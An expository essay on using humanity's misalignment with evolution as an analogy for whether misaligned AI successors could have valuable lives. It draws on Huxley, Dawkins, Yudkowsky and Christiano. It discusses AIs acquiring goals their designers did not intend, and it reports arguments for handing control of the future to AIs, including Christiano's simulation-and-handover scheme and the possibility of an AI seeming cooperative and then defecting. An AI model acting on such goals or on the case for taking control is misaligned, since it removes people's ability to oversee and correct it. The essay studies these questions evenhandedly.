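# Humanity's misalignment with evolution as an analogy for valuable AI successors

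## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on artificial intelligence use humanity's misalignment with evolution as an analogy when they argue about what AIs will want and whether an AI that wants the wrong things could still have a life worth living. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the people it produced care about love, art, fairness and many other things, and most of them think human life is worth having. Some writers conclude that AIs whose goals differ from those their makers set might have valuable lives too.

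The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that by Darwinian standards he is a horrible mistake, because he has chosen not to have children. He is happy with the choice, and if his genes don't like it, "they can go jump in the lake" (quoted in *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*). He is blunter than most people, but such choices are common. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy, among other examples listed in a Discover article. Couples who use the pill know that it prevents pregnancy, and they don't usually think their lives are worse for it.

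### Selection, fitness and proxy goals

Natural selection works on populations whose members vary and pass some of that variation on to their young. Variants that survive and reproduce better become more common in the next generation, and after many generations the result can look carefully engineered. Genes are what persists across generations, so biologists explain a trait by what it does for copies of the genes behind it, whichever bodies carry them. The Discover article gives the example of the worker bee, whose barbed stinger pulls her body apart. Genes for the barb spread anyway because the sting protects the queen, who carries copies of them.

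Inclusive genetic fitness measures how far an organism spreads copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to relatives, with help counted in proportion to relatedness. A gene for helping tends to spread when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the share of genes the two relatives have in common by descent (on average, a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins), *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *C* is the number the helper gives up. If the helper has one fewer child so that a full sister can raise three more, the condition is met, because *rB* is 1.5 and *C* is 1. If the help goes to a first cousin instead, *rB* is only 0.375, so the condition is not met.

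Animals do not need to calculate this sum. Genes cannot see the world or move muscles, so they affect behaviour only through the brains they help to build, and hunger, lust, affection and pride drive those brains. Each of these drives supplies what writers on AI call a proxy goal, which is something a creature or AI wants for its own sake because wanting it was once correlated with success at what evolution or training rewarded. Foragers were always at risk of food shortages, so a taste for sweet food helped them survive, and before contraception a desire for sex led to children. Sugar is now plentiful and birth control is available, but these desires have not changed. According to the Discover article, people lived as foragers for 99 percent of human existence, so selection has had little time to change them.

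Any statement about what selection was "for" is imprecise. The objective of selection is what natural selection would aim at if it were an agent, and writers usually take that to be inclusive genetic fitness. But *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on animals' genes and nervous systems, points out that DNA doesn't want anything in the way humans do. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one of the two participants eventually drops the idea that evolution has a utility function (a scoring of all possible outcomes, which an agent tries to maximize), because evolution does not plan ahead when it designs organisms. The same participant had already given a version of the analogy that doesn't need a utility function, in which a process selected very hard for one thing and produced an optimizer that tries to do something else. That version is enough for the argument about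 valuable AI lives.

In this report, an agent is misaligned when its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) differ from the objective of the process or designer that produced it. This definition applies regardless of how well the agent lives or whether its existence furthered that objective. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that humans are misaligned, counting them as an alignment success because human genes have outdone those of a typical great ape species by more than four orders of magnitude.

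### Training in the place of selection

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values by gradient descent. They choose a loss function *L*, which measures how far the network's output is from what they wanted; for a language model, this can be how badly it predicted the next word. The gradient of *L* is the direction in which small changes to the parameters θ would raise the loss fastest, so the procedure takes a small step the opposite way: θ_new = θ_old − η∇*L*(θ_old), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, a reward for successful behaviour takes the place of the loss. Nobody writes a goal directly into the parameters. If the finished system has goals, it has them because the parameter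 settings that produce them did well in training, much as humans have a sweet tooth because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce on the savanna.

Nobody directed natural selection for a purpose, whereas people choose an AI's loss function for a reason. The loss may therefore fail to capture what the developers want, and the AI may also come to want something other than a low loss. The participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* who doubts that evolution has a utility function thinks the analogy holds at both levels. Researchers keep the tweaks that produce impressive or useful results and patch the ones that go visibly wrong. Working this way could lead to a very powerful AI without ever giving it the goals the researchers would ultimately want.

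The other participant, Jacob, instead compares the genome to the short piece of code that specifies a network and its learning rule, a brain's learning in one lifetime to gradient descent, and evolution to the whole research field, with its many experiments and borrowed ideas. The choice of comparison affects how reassuring or alarming the human case should be. Jacob thinks humans have been aligned with evolution as a population even though most individuals have not, so he thinks a large population of AIs could likewise serve its makers' purposes in aggregate even if most individual AIs did not.

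### The premises

With these terms in place, the hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things for their own sake.
3. Human lives are valuable all the same.
4. AIs may stand to their human designers roughly as humans stand to natural selection, with final goals that differ from the ones the designers were after.
5. So misaligned AIs might live valuable lives.

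The claims about selection and human motives belong to biology and psychology. The claim that human lives are valuable is a value judgement, though few people would want to deny it. The claim about AIs is partly a forecast and partly an assumption that AI development resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

The argument is a counterexample to the claim that any agent which misses its maker's objective must lead a worthless life. Humans missed theirs, and their lives are not worthless, so the claim is false. This is a good inference, but it shows only that misaligned AI successors might have lives worth living. To show that they probably would, one would need to know what share of the misaligned minds that training could realistically produce would have such lives, and a single example is almost no evidence about that share.

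Writers who want to say something about the odds have to bring in evidence from outside the analogy, and they pull in different directions. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the optimistic case. Developers train AIs largely on human data, so even an AI with the wrong goals would probably have absorbed many human concepts of what matters. Consciousness may not be rare either. Octopuses and humans seem to have acquired it separately, since their last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. (For the premise that octopuses are conscious at all, the essay appeals to widespread belief, with its author's Twitter followers as the example.)

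*Human Values Are Contingent*, a web companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species care about beings unlike themselves, and they think such care is much less likely still to appear spontaneously in an AI. The 1 percent is an illustration rather than an estimate. Anyone who holds a view like this can accept the whole numbered argument and still expect almost nothing from it in practice.

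### Three conclusions that often run together

"Valuable lives" is ambiguous, and discussions of the analogy slide between three claims:

- The AIs' lives would be good for the AIs.
- The AIs' lives would be good by our considered standards, meaning the ones people would stand by after careful thought.
- Humans should accept replacement by an AI successor, that is, by an AI or a civilization of AIs that directs the future in their place.

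Many philosophers think an AI's life can go well or badly for it only if the AI is conscious, and some think having preferences is enough. Human-like goals are not obviously required. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares an imagined civilization of conscious paperclip makers, who get real satisfaction from each new paperclip, with a human who longs for a luxury wristwatch. Neither object seems to matter much in itself, but getting it could be good for the one who wanted it.

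It is less clear whether such lives would be good by our considered standards, and the answer depends on whose standards we use. A total utilitarian, who adds up welfare wherever it occurs, would count the paperclip makers' satisfaction in full. Somebody who thinks a good life needs friendship, beauty or understanding might find very little of value in the same civilization. People with cosmopolitan values, who care about the lives and aims of very different minds whatever they are made of, will approve of a wider range of successors than most. But even they need something to care about. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI that turns everything into paperclips without being conscious, makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip technology. Nothing in that future is good for the AI, and hardly anyone would think it good on reflection.

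The word "considered" matters because human preferences as they stand may not be the right target for AI. Dale and Saad raise this doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, noting that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI that fell short of those preferences would not be worse for that reason.

Accepting replacement is a further step because it is a decision about what to do. It requires comparing replacement with other possible futures and taking a view on what anyone owes to the people now alive. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* finds no strong reason, on total utilitarian grounds, to expect less value from unaligned AIs than from aligned ones. But it still counts human extinction as bad, chiefly because everyone living at the time would die, and it regards technical work on alignment as clearly beneficial for anyone who gives weight to those people or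 to the survival of the species.

People sometimes argue directly from evolution to replacement. *Why I am not a successionist* reports one such argument, that anyone who is glad chimps evolved into humans should be equally glad of an accurate, much faster simulation of such a process, whose simulated descendants then come out to repopulate the world. The author concedes that this might be fine if the simulation were faithful and started from the author's own family, but replies that AI researchers are not planning anything like this.

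One can also favour handing power to AIs without relying on the analogy. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. The conditions for the handover include strong evidence of alignment and a record of good low-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog mentions evolution mainly to contrast it with AI development, since evolution was blind and morally indifferent, whereas the makers of AI can have moral aims.

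At most, the numbered argument can establish the claims about the AIs' own good and about our considered standards. It contains no premise about what humans should give up.

### The same facts as a warning

The analogy is better known as a warning that training will not give AIs the goals their developers intend. The essay *A central AI alignment problem*, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes from at the start, describes ancestral apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not work out that either activity served their fitness. Their descendants can work this out, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

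The essay predicts that AI will follow the same course. While a system's abilities are limited, its proxy goals lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goals would, so the system looks aligned. As its abilities grow, the proxy goals lead to different behaviour. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and humans did not adopt its objective, so developers should not assume that AI will be aligned by default.

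*If Anyone Builds It* extends the warning to kindness. It speculates that early hominids predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and came to really feel some of what they were simulating, which would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Evolution could take this shortcut because the predictor and the predicted had the same kind of brain, but gradient descent can't, because an AI doesn't start out with a humanlike brain to use as a template. The book admits that this story is oversimplified. If it is even roughly right, though, humans may owe the kindness in their misalignment with evolution to an accident that AI training will not repeat. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that training on human text might make up for some of this, but allows that an AI could learn human concepts without sharing human preferences.

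The warning and the hopeful argument share most of their premises: selection shaped humans for fitness, humans want other things, and AIs may likewise end up with goals their designers didn't intend. The warning needs no further premise, because a gap between intended and actual goals is already bad for whoever intended the goals. The hopeful argument adds that human lives are valuable, and it focuses on how things turned out for the misaligned creatures themselves. A person can consistently accept both. They conflict only when people who give the warning also claim that a future run by misaligned AIs would have almost no value. If humans turned out not to be misaligned with evolution, both arguments would lose their example.

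Critics of the hopeful argument make two main replies. They say it assumes its conclusion, because people judge human lives valuable using the values that misalignment gave them. They also say it ignores the designer's standpoint, which means judging an outcome by the goals of whoever or whatever made the agent. Humans would be in the designer's position in relation to AI.

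## 1893 to 2009: human values as by-products of natural selection

The idea that people might be at odds with the process that made them is much older than AI research. In 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, gave a lecture called *Evolution and Ethics*, which set human morality against what he called the cosmic process. He meant the whole course of change in nature, which among living things works through a struggle for existence. Humans did well in that struggle because they were cunning, sociable and curious, and also ferocious when opposed. Some of these qualities became defects once people lived in organized societies. Huxley thought civilized people would gladly see "the ape and tiger die" in them, but that the old impulses persist and cause much misery.

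Huxley set an ethical process against the cosmic process. The ethical process restrains the strong and tries to fit as many people as possible to survive. He thought society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it. He was arguing with contemporaries who drew moral lessons from evolution. The "fittest" in "survival of the fittest" are not necessarily the best, because fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, Huxley observed, the fittest plants there might be lichens and diatoms. Evolution produced immoral sentiments as well as moral ones, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Knowing how both kinds of sentiment arose gives nobody a new reason to prefer the good ones.

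Huxley already makes most of the claims about humans that the hopeful argument relies on. An indifferent process made people, and they pursue ends that it does not serve. He also cautiously supports the claim that human lives are valuable, since he guesses that people who have never felt the joys that make life worth living are about as rare as people who have never known grief. But he counts pain among the products of evolution, and thinks it reaches its highest level in civilized humans.

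Huxley overstated the case when he said that virtue is in all respects opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. He himself lists sociability among the things that brought humans success, and he notes that wolves could not hunt in packs without an unspoken understanding that they won't attack one another during the chase. In a note to the lecture he concedes that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, just as the governor of a steam engine (the device that limits its speed) is part of the engine. Selection can also favour helping relatives even when this reduces the helper's own reproduction, provided that *rB* > *C*. So when people restrain their aggression out of affection or a sense of fairness, one set of evolved tendencies is probably holding back another.

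Richard Dawkins took up the theme in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which describes genes as unconscious replicators (things that get copied) without foresight. A replicator can't give up a short-term advantage, even when doing so would benefit it in the long run. Humans can imagine the long run, so Dawkins argues that "we, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." People can even try to cultivate a disinterested altruism, which he thinks has no place in nature.

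The passage leaves unclear what motivates the rebels. Foresight helps people get what they want, but it doesn't determine what they want, and a cruel person can plan ahead as well as a kind one. Anyone who rebels against their genes must already care about something other than copying them, and those genes helped build the brain that makes them care about it.

### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

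The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides offered an explanation that does not require the rebellion. In the 1980s many researchers studied human behaviour by asking how well it maximized fitness in present conditions. One of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested that a species' varied social strategies might all express a single underlying rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring reared to maturity. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that this approach confuses evolution with psychology. Evolution involves feedback, because designs that reproduce better become more common. Some parts of the mind also work by feedback, such as hunger, which drives an animal towards food until it has eaten enough. Because both processes look goal-directed, it is easy to mistake evolution's "goal" of fitness for the organism's own goal, even though hunger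 is directed at food rather than fitness.

They also argue that today's designs exist because they worked in earlier environments, and that selection could not adapt them in advance to this one. Present behaviour therefore serves fitness only as far as the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the design. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise holds that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past. A trait can be an adaptation and still harm fitness now. Conversely, donating to a sperm bank may greatly increase a man's fitness, but selection has had no time to build a craving for it.

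Two years later, Tooby and Cosmides condensed this in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describing organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer acts on whatever drives and habits it inherited, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out which action best spreads its genes in each new situation.

The taste for sugar helped foragers through food shortages. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra sweet helping adds 10 units to a forager's reproductive prospects in a lean week and subtracts 1 unit in a week of plenty. If half of all weeks are lean, always taking the extra helping gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units a week, so selection favours a strong liking for sweetness.

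The liking that evolved makes no reference to descendants or even to calories, which is why people also enjoy artificial sweeteners. If the same person lives near a supermarket, perhaps one week in a hundred is lean. The habit's average effect becomes 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.89 units, a loss, but chocolate tastes as good as ever. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds did maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

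A chess program maximizes its estimate of its position by executing instructions, so the fact that humans execute adaptations doesn't by itself show that they aren't maximizing anything. The difference between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness shows up in unfamiliar conditions. A good chess program still searches for winning moves in a position that has never occurred before, whereas people's tastes don't adjust in a supermarket to favor whatever food would help them leave more descendants. Only a few people plan their lives around having as many children as they can.

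On this account, a couple who use the pill aren't rebelling against evolution, because neither they nor their ancestors ever had the goal of producing as many descendants as possible. Human goals always differed from the objective of selection, and new technology made the difference easy to see.

### Creatures who care, from a process that doesn't

Between 2007 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied these ideas to the question of what AIs might want, in a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *An Alien God*, from November 2007, describes natural selection as the designer that people had long looked for behind living things, but one with no mind and no kindness. Joe Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* repeats some of Yudkowsky's examples of nature's indifference, such as parasitic wasp larvae eating their way out of caterpillars and old elephants starving when their last set of teeth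 falls out. The elephant's death need not involve malice, since an elephant that old will probably have few more calves, so a gene for another set of teeth would spread slowly if at all.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, which followed eleven days later, asks why selection didn't make creatures who care only about inclusive genetic fitness, since they seem clearly fitter than humans. In Yudkowsky's description, they would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves when too ill to be a net help.

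Such creatures would be very hard to build, because they would need to reason reliably from each action to its distant effects on copies of their genes. Selection does no such reasoning, since it works through consequences that have already happened. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, so for nearly all of human history no brain could have aimed at fitness as such. Selection instead built up many separate proxy goals, making humans "a thousand shards of desire", in Yudkowsky's phrase. Their values are contingent in that a different ancestral history would have left them with different ones.

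In the dialogue *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how an unloving, mindless universe could have produced minds capable of love. One speaker says that natural selection explains it. The other replies that natural selection is cruel and selects for relative success. Suppose couples must raise two children on average to keep the population steady, and a gene leaves couples who carry it with 1.8 while reducing everyone else to 1.2. The gene spreads while the population shrinks, so a species can evolve to extinction.

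Love could still evolve because genes in caring parents did better than their rivals. What selection rewarded was the effect on surviving offspring, but the drive it produced was a real attachment to the child, which parents go on feeling when it does nothing for their genes. The same goes for friendship and for many of the other things people would least like to lose. Nothing in the process valued any of them. (In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the kindness of humans out to be an accident of this sort.)

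This is the premise that gives the hopeful argument its force: a process that cared about nothing produced something precious.

But Yudkowsky also saw that if good values are so rare among possible minds, the universe would seem extraordinarily lucky to have arrived at human ones. He calls the outcome a moral miracle, then says it isn't really a miracle, because people judge it fortunate by standards that the same history gave them. A species that cared only about paperclips could be just as grateful for its own evolution. This is another reason, besides the human case being a single example, not to use it to estimate the odds that AIs will have good values.

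### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky drew the pessimistic conclusion in January 2009. *Value is Fragile* claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the "metamorals" by which people criticize and revise their morals. He says a full defence would require retracing about three quarters of his blog posts, so the essay mostly states and illustrates the view.

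It opens with an imagined opponent who holds cosmopolitan values and would be content with a galactic civilization of agents who are nothing like us but find value and interest in their own goals. Yudkowsky would welcome such a civilization too, including strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to share, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right. He disagrees with the opponent about how it could come about. A cosmopolitan has given up only the goals that look most obviously human. Wanting sentient beings who have varied experiences, learn, and choose freely is already a long list of requirements, and those requirements exist in human brains.

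He gives three examples of minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part of it:

- A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants good feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that puts no value on subjective experience makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he is not sure this one is possible.)

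Yudkowsky expects that most possible minds with a fixed goal would explore only as much as the goal required, so a successful mind need not get bored as humans do. His argument rests on the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Suppose that each activity gives a fixed reward, unknown until the agent tries it, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, and that the best one so far gives *b*. An agent that tries something new gets *b* − 5 less on average in that round. It then gains an average of (10 − *b*)²/20 in every later round, because it switches only if the new activity is better. When *b* is 9, the agent loses 4 in the first round and gains 0.05 in each later one, so trying something new is worthwhile only if more than 80 rounds remain. When *b* is 9.9, it is worthwhile only if more than 9,800 remain. When *b* is 10, the agent should never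 try anything new again. Humans, however, tire of a favourite song even when they have nothing better to listen to. Evolution seems to have turned a useful habit of exploring into a desire for novelty for its own sake.

Whether leaving out one value would ruin everything depends on how values combine. If the worth of a future were the sum of its scores for friendship, novelty, consciousness and so on, losing one would be a partial loss. But if its worth, *U*, were the lowest of those scores, an AI that maximized the lowest score other than novelty would have no reason to raise novelty above zero, and *U* would then be zero too. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission could have this effect.

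*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fairly robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the danger lies in defining them. Suppose an AI has *U* exactly right but also cares about something irrelevant, *W*, which always scores between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the best world by *U* alone and *y* the world the AI chooses by maximizing *U* + *W*. Then *U*(*y*) ≥ *U*(*x*) + *W*(*x*) − *W*(*y*) ≥ *U*(*x*) − 1. The extra goal lowers *U* by at most one unit, which is trivial if a good future is worth thousands. An extra goal can therefore be harmless where a missing value would be fatal. An AI with either flaw is "misaligned", and the definition alone doesn't settle which flaw a badly trained AI would have.

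The three examples also rest on judgements not everybody shares. A total utilitarian who cares only about pleasure might consider one blissful experience repeated across the galaxy a very good outcome. And the argument is about futures that a single goal system shapes thoroughly. Several AIs that had to compete or bargain might leave room for many things that none of them valued.

Yudkowsky's "no free lunch" principle, that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them acts to create them, is also open to question. A reader commenting on *On the fragility of values* objects that things can appear in large quantities without anyone aiming at them. The modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, though nobody is trying to maximize it. Love is a more awkward example for Yudkowsky, because by his own account it first appeared without a goal system acting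 to create it. The principle is more plausible for a world that a powerful optimizer has already taken over, where anything the optimizer doesn't value has to survive as a side effect or go unnoticed. Natural selection was slow and clumsy and left plenty of room for side effects, but an AI that was much better at achieving its goals might leave very little.

### Whether contingent origins matter

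The evolutionary origin of human values can make them look arbitrary. If people love their children because doing so once helped spread genes, and would have loved something else had history gone differently, perhaps love isn't worth much. That would undermine the premise that human lives are valuable, and the hopeful argument that depends on it.

The usual reply is that explaining where a value came from doesn't show that it is worthless. Huxley said this about beauty. He expected people to understand one day how the aesthetic faculty evolved, and thought that this would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's sense that one thing is beautiful and another ugly. Yudkowsky reports that he felt less ashamed of values that seemed "provincial" once he realized that the grander, universal-sounding ones had the same history. A person who dismisses love as a mere product of evolution has to use some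 standard to do it, and that standard has a history too. (Whether evolution undermines belief in moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes is a different dispute.)

People reject some of the traits they inherited through evolution. Many would give up their craving for sugar if they could, and quite a few would give up the tendency to hate outsiders, but hardly anyone wants to stop loving their children. People decide which traits to keep by asking how each fits with the other things they care about. They can't decide by whether a trait has an evolutionary explanation, because all three do.

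This is a good defence of human values, but it supports the hopeful argument less than it may seem to. If contingent origins don't make a value worthless, then an AI's goals aren't worthless merely because they arose by accident in training, but that origin doesn't make them good either. To judge them, one would have to look at what the AI wanted and what its life was like.

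## 2018: Paul Christiano on when an unaligned AI would be a good successor

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked which unaligned AIs people should be glad to see in charge of the future. In his blog post *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, he imagines that AI systems built by humans spread throughout the universe and achieve their goals. This could be good because the AIs are aligned, which for Christiano means they are trying to do what people want. It could also be good because the AIs, though unaligned, are flourishing on their own terms and their flourishing has value.

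Christiano spent most of his time on the first possibility and considered the second a plausible plan B. If forced to guess, he would say this plan recovers 25 percent of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent. The topic also scared him a bit because it might encourage people to hope for the best without good reason.

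### Children and corporations

Christiano writes that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. (*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* later quoted this.) These people agree that it would be a mistake to turn the universe over to a paperclip maximizer, but they don't think a real AI would want anything so dull.

Christiano suspects that these people are thinking of AIs as children. He replies that it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations, though he thinks both comparisons are far from accurate. Our automated children might fill the galaxy with some strange equivalent of art, but an automated PepsiCo might fill it with some strange equivalent of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

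In a podcast interview soon afterwards, he described how people can use evolution to support the same intuition. Some alignment researchers are terrified by modern machine learning because it is a blind search and nobody knows what it will produce. An optimist can answer that a blind search also produced humans, and may add that we would have resented ancestors who tried to set our values permanently, so we shouldn't do that to AIs. Christiano thought the comparison with ancestors was reasonable to consider but didn't want to rely on it much. His interviewer was less convinced, because people today are built much like people of 500 years ago, while an AI might be built quite differently.

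Christiano also separates whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose suffering matters in its own right, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. People who sympathize with AIs tend to merge these questions. He thinks people should avoid mistreating a conscious AI, but they needn't give it the galaxy. In the long run, he thinks the AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. He told a commenter that if people don't intrinsically value the things an AI wants, a lucky overlap with what they do value probably won't make the outcome good. For example, an AI might want to make objects that happen to be conscious and have good experiences. Since nobody would be designing them for good experiences, he would expect them to have too little value to matter.

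That is close to Yudkowsky's "no free lunch" principle, and it requires more of a successor than the hopeful argument usually does. Happy paperclip makers might have lives that are good for them, but on Christiano's view this would not make them good successors.

He expected the two questions to become harder to separate because developers would be able to optimize AIs to seem sympathetic. An AI with the goals of an automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a monster. He also recognized the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

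### Rerunning evolution

Within the alignment community, Christiano often met the opposite view, that no unaligned AI would be a good successor. To argue that at least some would be, he imagines an approach to building AI that he admits is implausible:

1. Start with a simulation of Earth.
2. Keep waiting or restarting until evolution produces human-level intelligence and a civilization.
3. When the civilization is slightly less mature than ours, show it the real world and hand over control.

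A commenter wondered how a less mature civilization could also be more powerful than ours. Christiano replied that its members would already run on computers, living perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, and could overtake us quickly once they had control. An ecological disaster would threaten them much less. They would also have an easier alignment problem, because the AIs they built wouldn't think much faster than they did.

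This is the strongest form of the analogy with evolution, because natural selection itself makes the successor, on a planet like ours. The usual version relies on a rough resemblance between AI development and natural selection, which critics can attack at many points. If selection gave early humans a love for their children, it might do the same for creatures in the simulation. Even if human kindness was an accident, as Yudkowsky and Soares speculate, a second run of evolution would have some chance of repeating it.

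Christiano conceded in the interview that the simulated civilization might be much worse than ours by the values humans have now. The two civilizations are on a par only for someone who doesn't yet know what values either run of evolution produced. People who already have human values need a further reason to judge from that position.

Christiano asks how much one could change the simulation before the beings it produced stopped being good successors. The simulated planets might be 10 percent smaller than real ones, the programmers might choose some of the chance events to favour life, or a smaller population might evolve for more generations. He has a weak intuition that none of this makes a big moral difference. The case is weaker for an AI made by gradient descent. A language model has no ancestors that raised young or had to get along with neighbours. It may still share more with us than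 an alien would, but that would be because it learned from human writing, which is a different reason from the parallel with evolution.

Christiano said in the interview that nobody will run the scheme, because nobody can produce a civilization from exactly the same distribution as ours, meaning the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. The scheme is meant to show that at least one kind of unaligned AI would be acceptable, and so to raise the question of which others would be.

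### The golden rule and the interstellar shuffle

Christiano steps back from human values because of the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. He wants to relieve the suffering of people in abject poverty and animals on factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want their help if the situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would hesitate to harm the people of Alpha Centauri for humanity's benefit.

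An unaligned AI may be in a similar position to those aliens. Humans got here first and can refuse to create it, but refusing might mean accepting a serious risk of extinction, or of ending up with an AI nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of civilizations as we do. He grants that real AIs would almost certainly differ, which makes the question very confusing.

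A second argument, which he calls crazy, is about cooperation. If every civilization followed the simulation scheme, each would give up its own world and receive one from the civilization that had simulated it. The same range of values would control the universe, though in different places, and no civilization would have run a 10 percent risk of extinction.

But some civilizations will accept a world and never give one up. Suppose 100 civilizations face the choice and half are cooperative. If the cooperative ones try to build aligned AI and one in ten goes extinct, their values still govern 45 of their 50 worlds. If they instead hand over their worlds to whatever civilization their simulation produces, half of the newcomers will be uncooperative, and cooperative values will govern only 25.

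Christiano's solution is to test the simulated civilization first and hand over control only if it would do the same for others. All 50 worlds then stay under the control of cooperative civilizations. The simulated civilization must be selective too, because handing control to one that would give its world to anyone is no better than handing it to a random civilization. If only one civilization in ten would accept the trade, finding a partner takes ten attempts on average.

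The trade makes sense under updateless decision theory, under which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which position they occupy. Christiano thinks it should also appeal to a causal decision theorist, who considers only an action's effects, because we may ourselves be a simulated civilization that someone else is testing. In that case, being willing to hand over control is how we get out of the simulation.

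Suppose a selfish civilization assigns a value of 1 to controlling a real world and 0 to every other outcome, and let *s* be its probability that it is inside a test. Cooperating is worth *s*, since it helps only inside the test. Gambling on aligned AI is worth 0.9(1 − *s*), since it helps only outside. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.47. If the civilization isn't wholly selfish, and values another civilization's success half as much as its own, an *s* of about 0.29 makes cooperating as good as gambling. Nobody knows what *s* is, and Christiano adds that the argument depends on how well the testers can read intentions and on whether a civilization could look nice and then defect.

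A commenter asked whether Christiano was counting the golden rule twice, as a reason to care about aliens and as a strategy for dealing with them. Christiano answered that the intuition comes before any clear separation between values and decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain it, he would treat it as weaker evidence about what to value. An ordinary AI trained by gradient descent has no world to give up and does not face the same choice as its makers. If the golden rule is only a strategy for such choices, it gives us little reason to hand that AI anything.

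### How good a successor would have to be

Christiano considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, a future with aligned AI is worth 1, and a future under the successor is worth *v*, then the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Handing over control is therefore better only if *v* is above 0.9. More generally, if the risk of extinction is *p*, *v* must be above 1 − *p*.

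That standard is demanding. If *v* were 0.25, in line with Christiano's guess about how much of the lost value unaligned AI would recover, handing over would be better only if the alternative carried more than a 75 percent risk of extinction. He said in the interview that replacing humanity with a successor half as good would still be half as bad as extinction.

But 0.25 might be an average over very different AIs. If a quarter of them would create futures as good as an aligned AI's and the rest would create nothing of value, someone who could tell them apart could raise *v* from 0.25 to 1 by building one of the good ones. This helps explain why Christiano called the question of which AIs are good successors his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. He thought people had given it very little attention, even compared with alignment.

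Christiano was mostly asking what successors would do with the other stars and galaxies, so the calculation largely leaves out what would happen to people on Earth. Anyone who also cares about the people alive at the handover should lower *v* if the successor would harm them.

Even if Christiano knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one. People with an aligned AI can keep thinking about what they want, and may still decide to hand over control later. Handing control to an unaligned AI is hard to reverse.

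### Objections from the comments

Several readers of the post doubted that it described unaligned AI. One pointed out that we can value the pleasures and loves of creatures very unlike us, but not the success of an agent motivated purely by hatred, or one whose goal is to suffer as much as possible. The commenter argued that anyone who would welcome the simulated civilization must hope its values are more or less good by human standards, so an "unaligned" AI is morally valuable when it is in fact aligned, whether or not anyone designed it to be.

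Another reader answered with Christiano's own narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants. An AI that buys its owner apples, not realizing the owner prefers oranges, is still aligned in this sense. The simulated civilization isn't, even if it builds a future we would love, because it is pursuing its own ends. The first commenter accepted that this cleared up the confusion, but maintained that an AI's moral worth depends on what it actually does.

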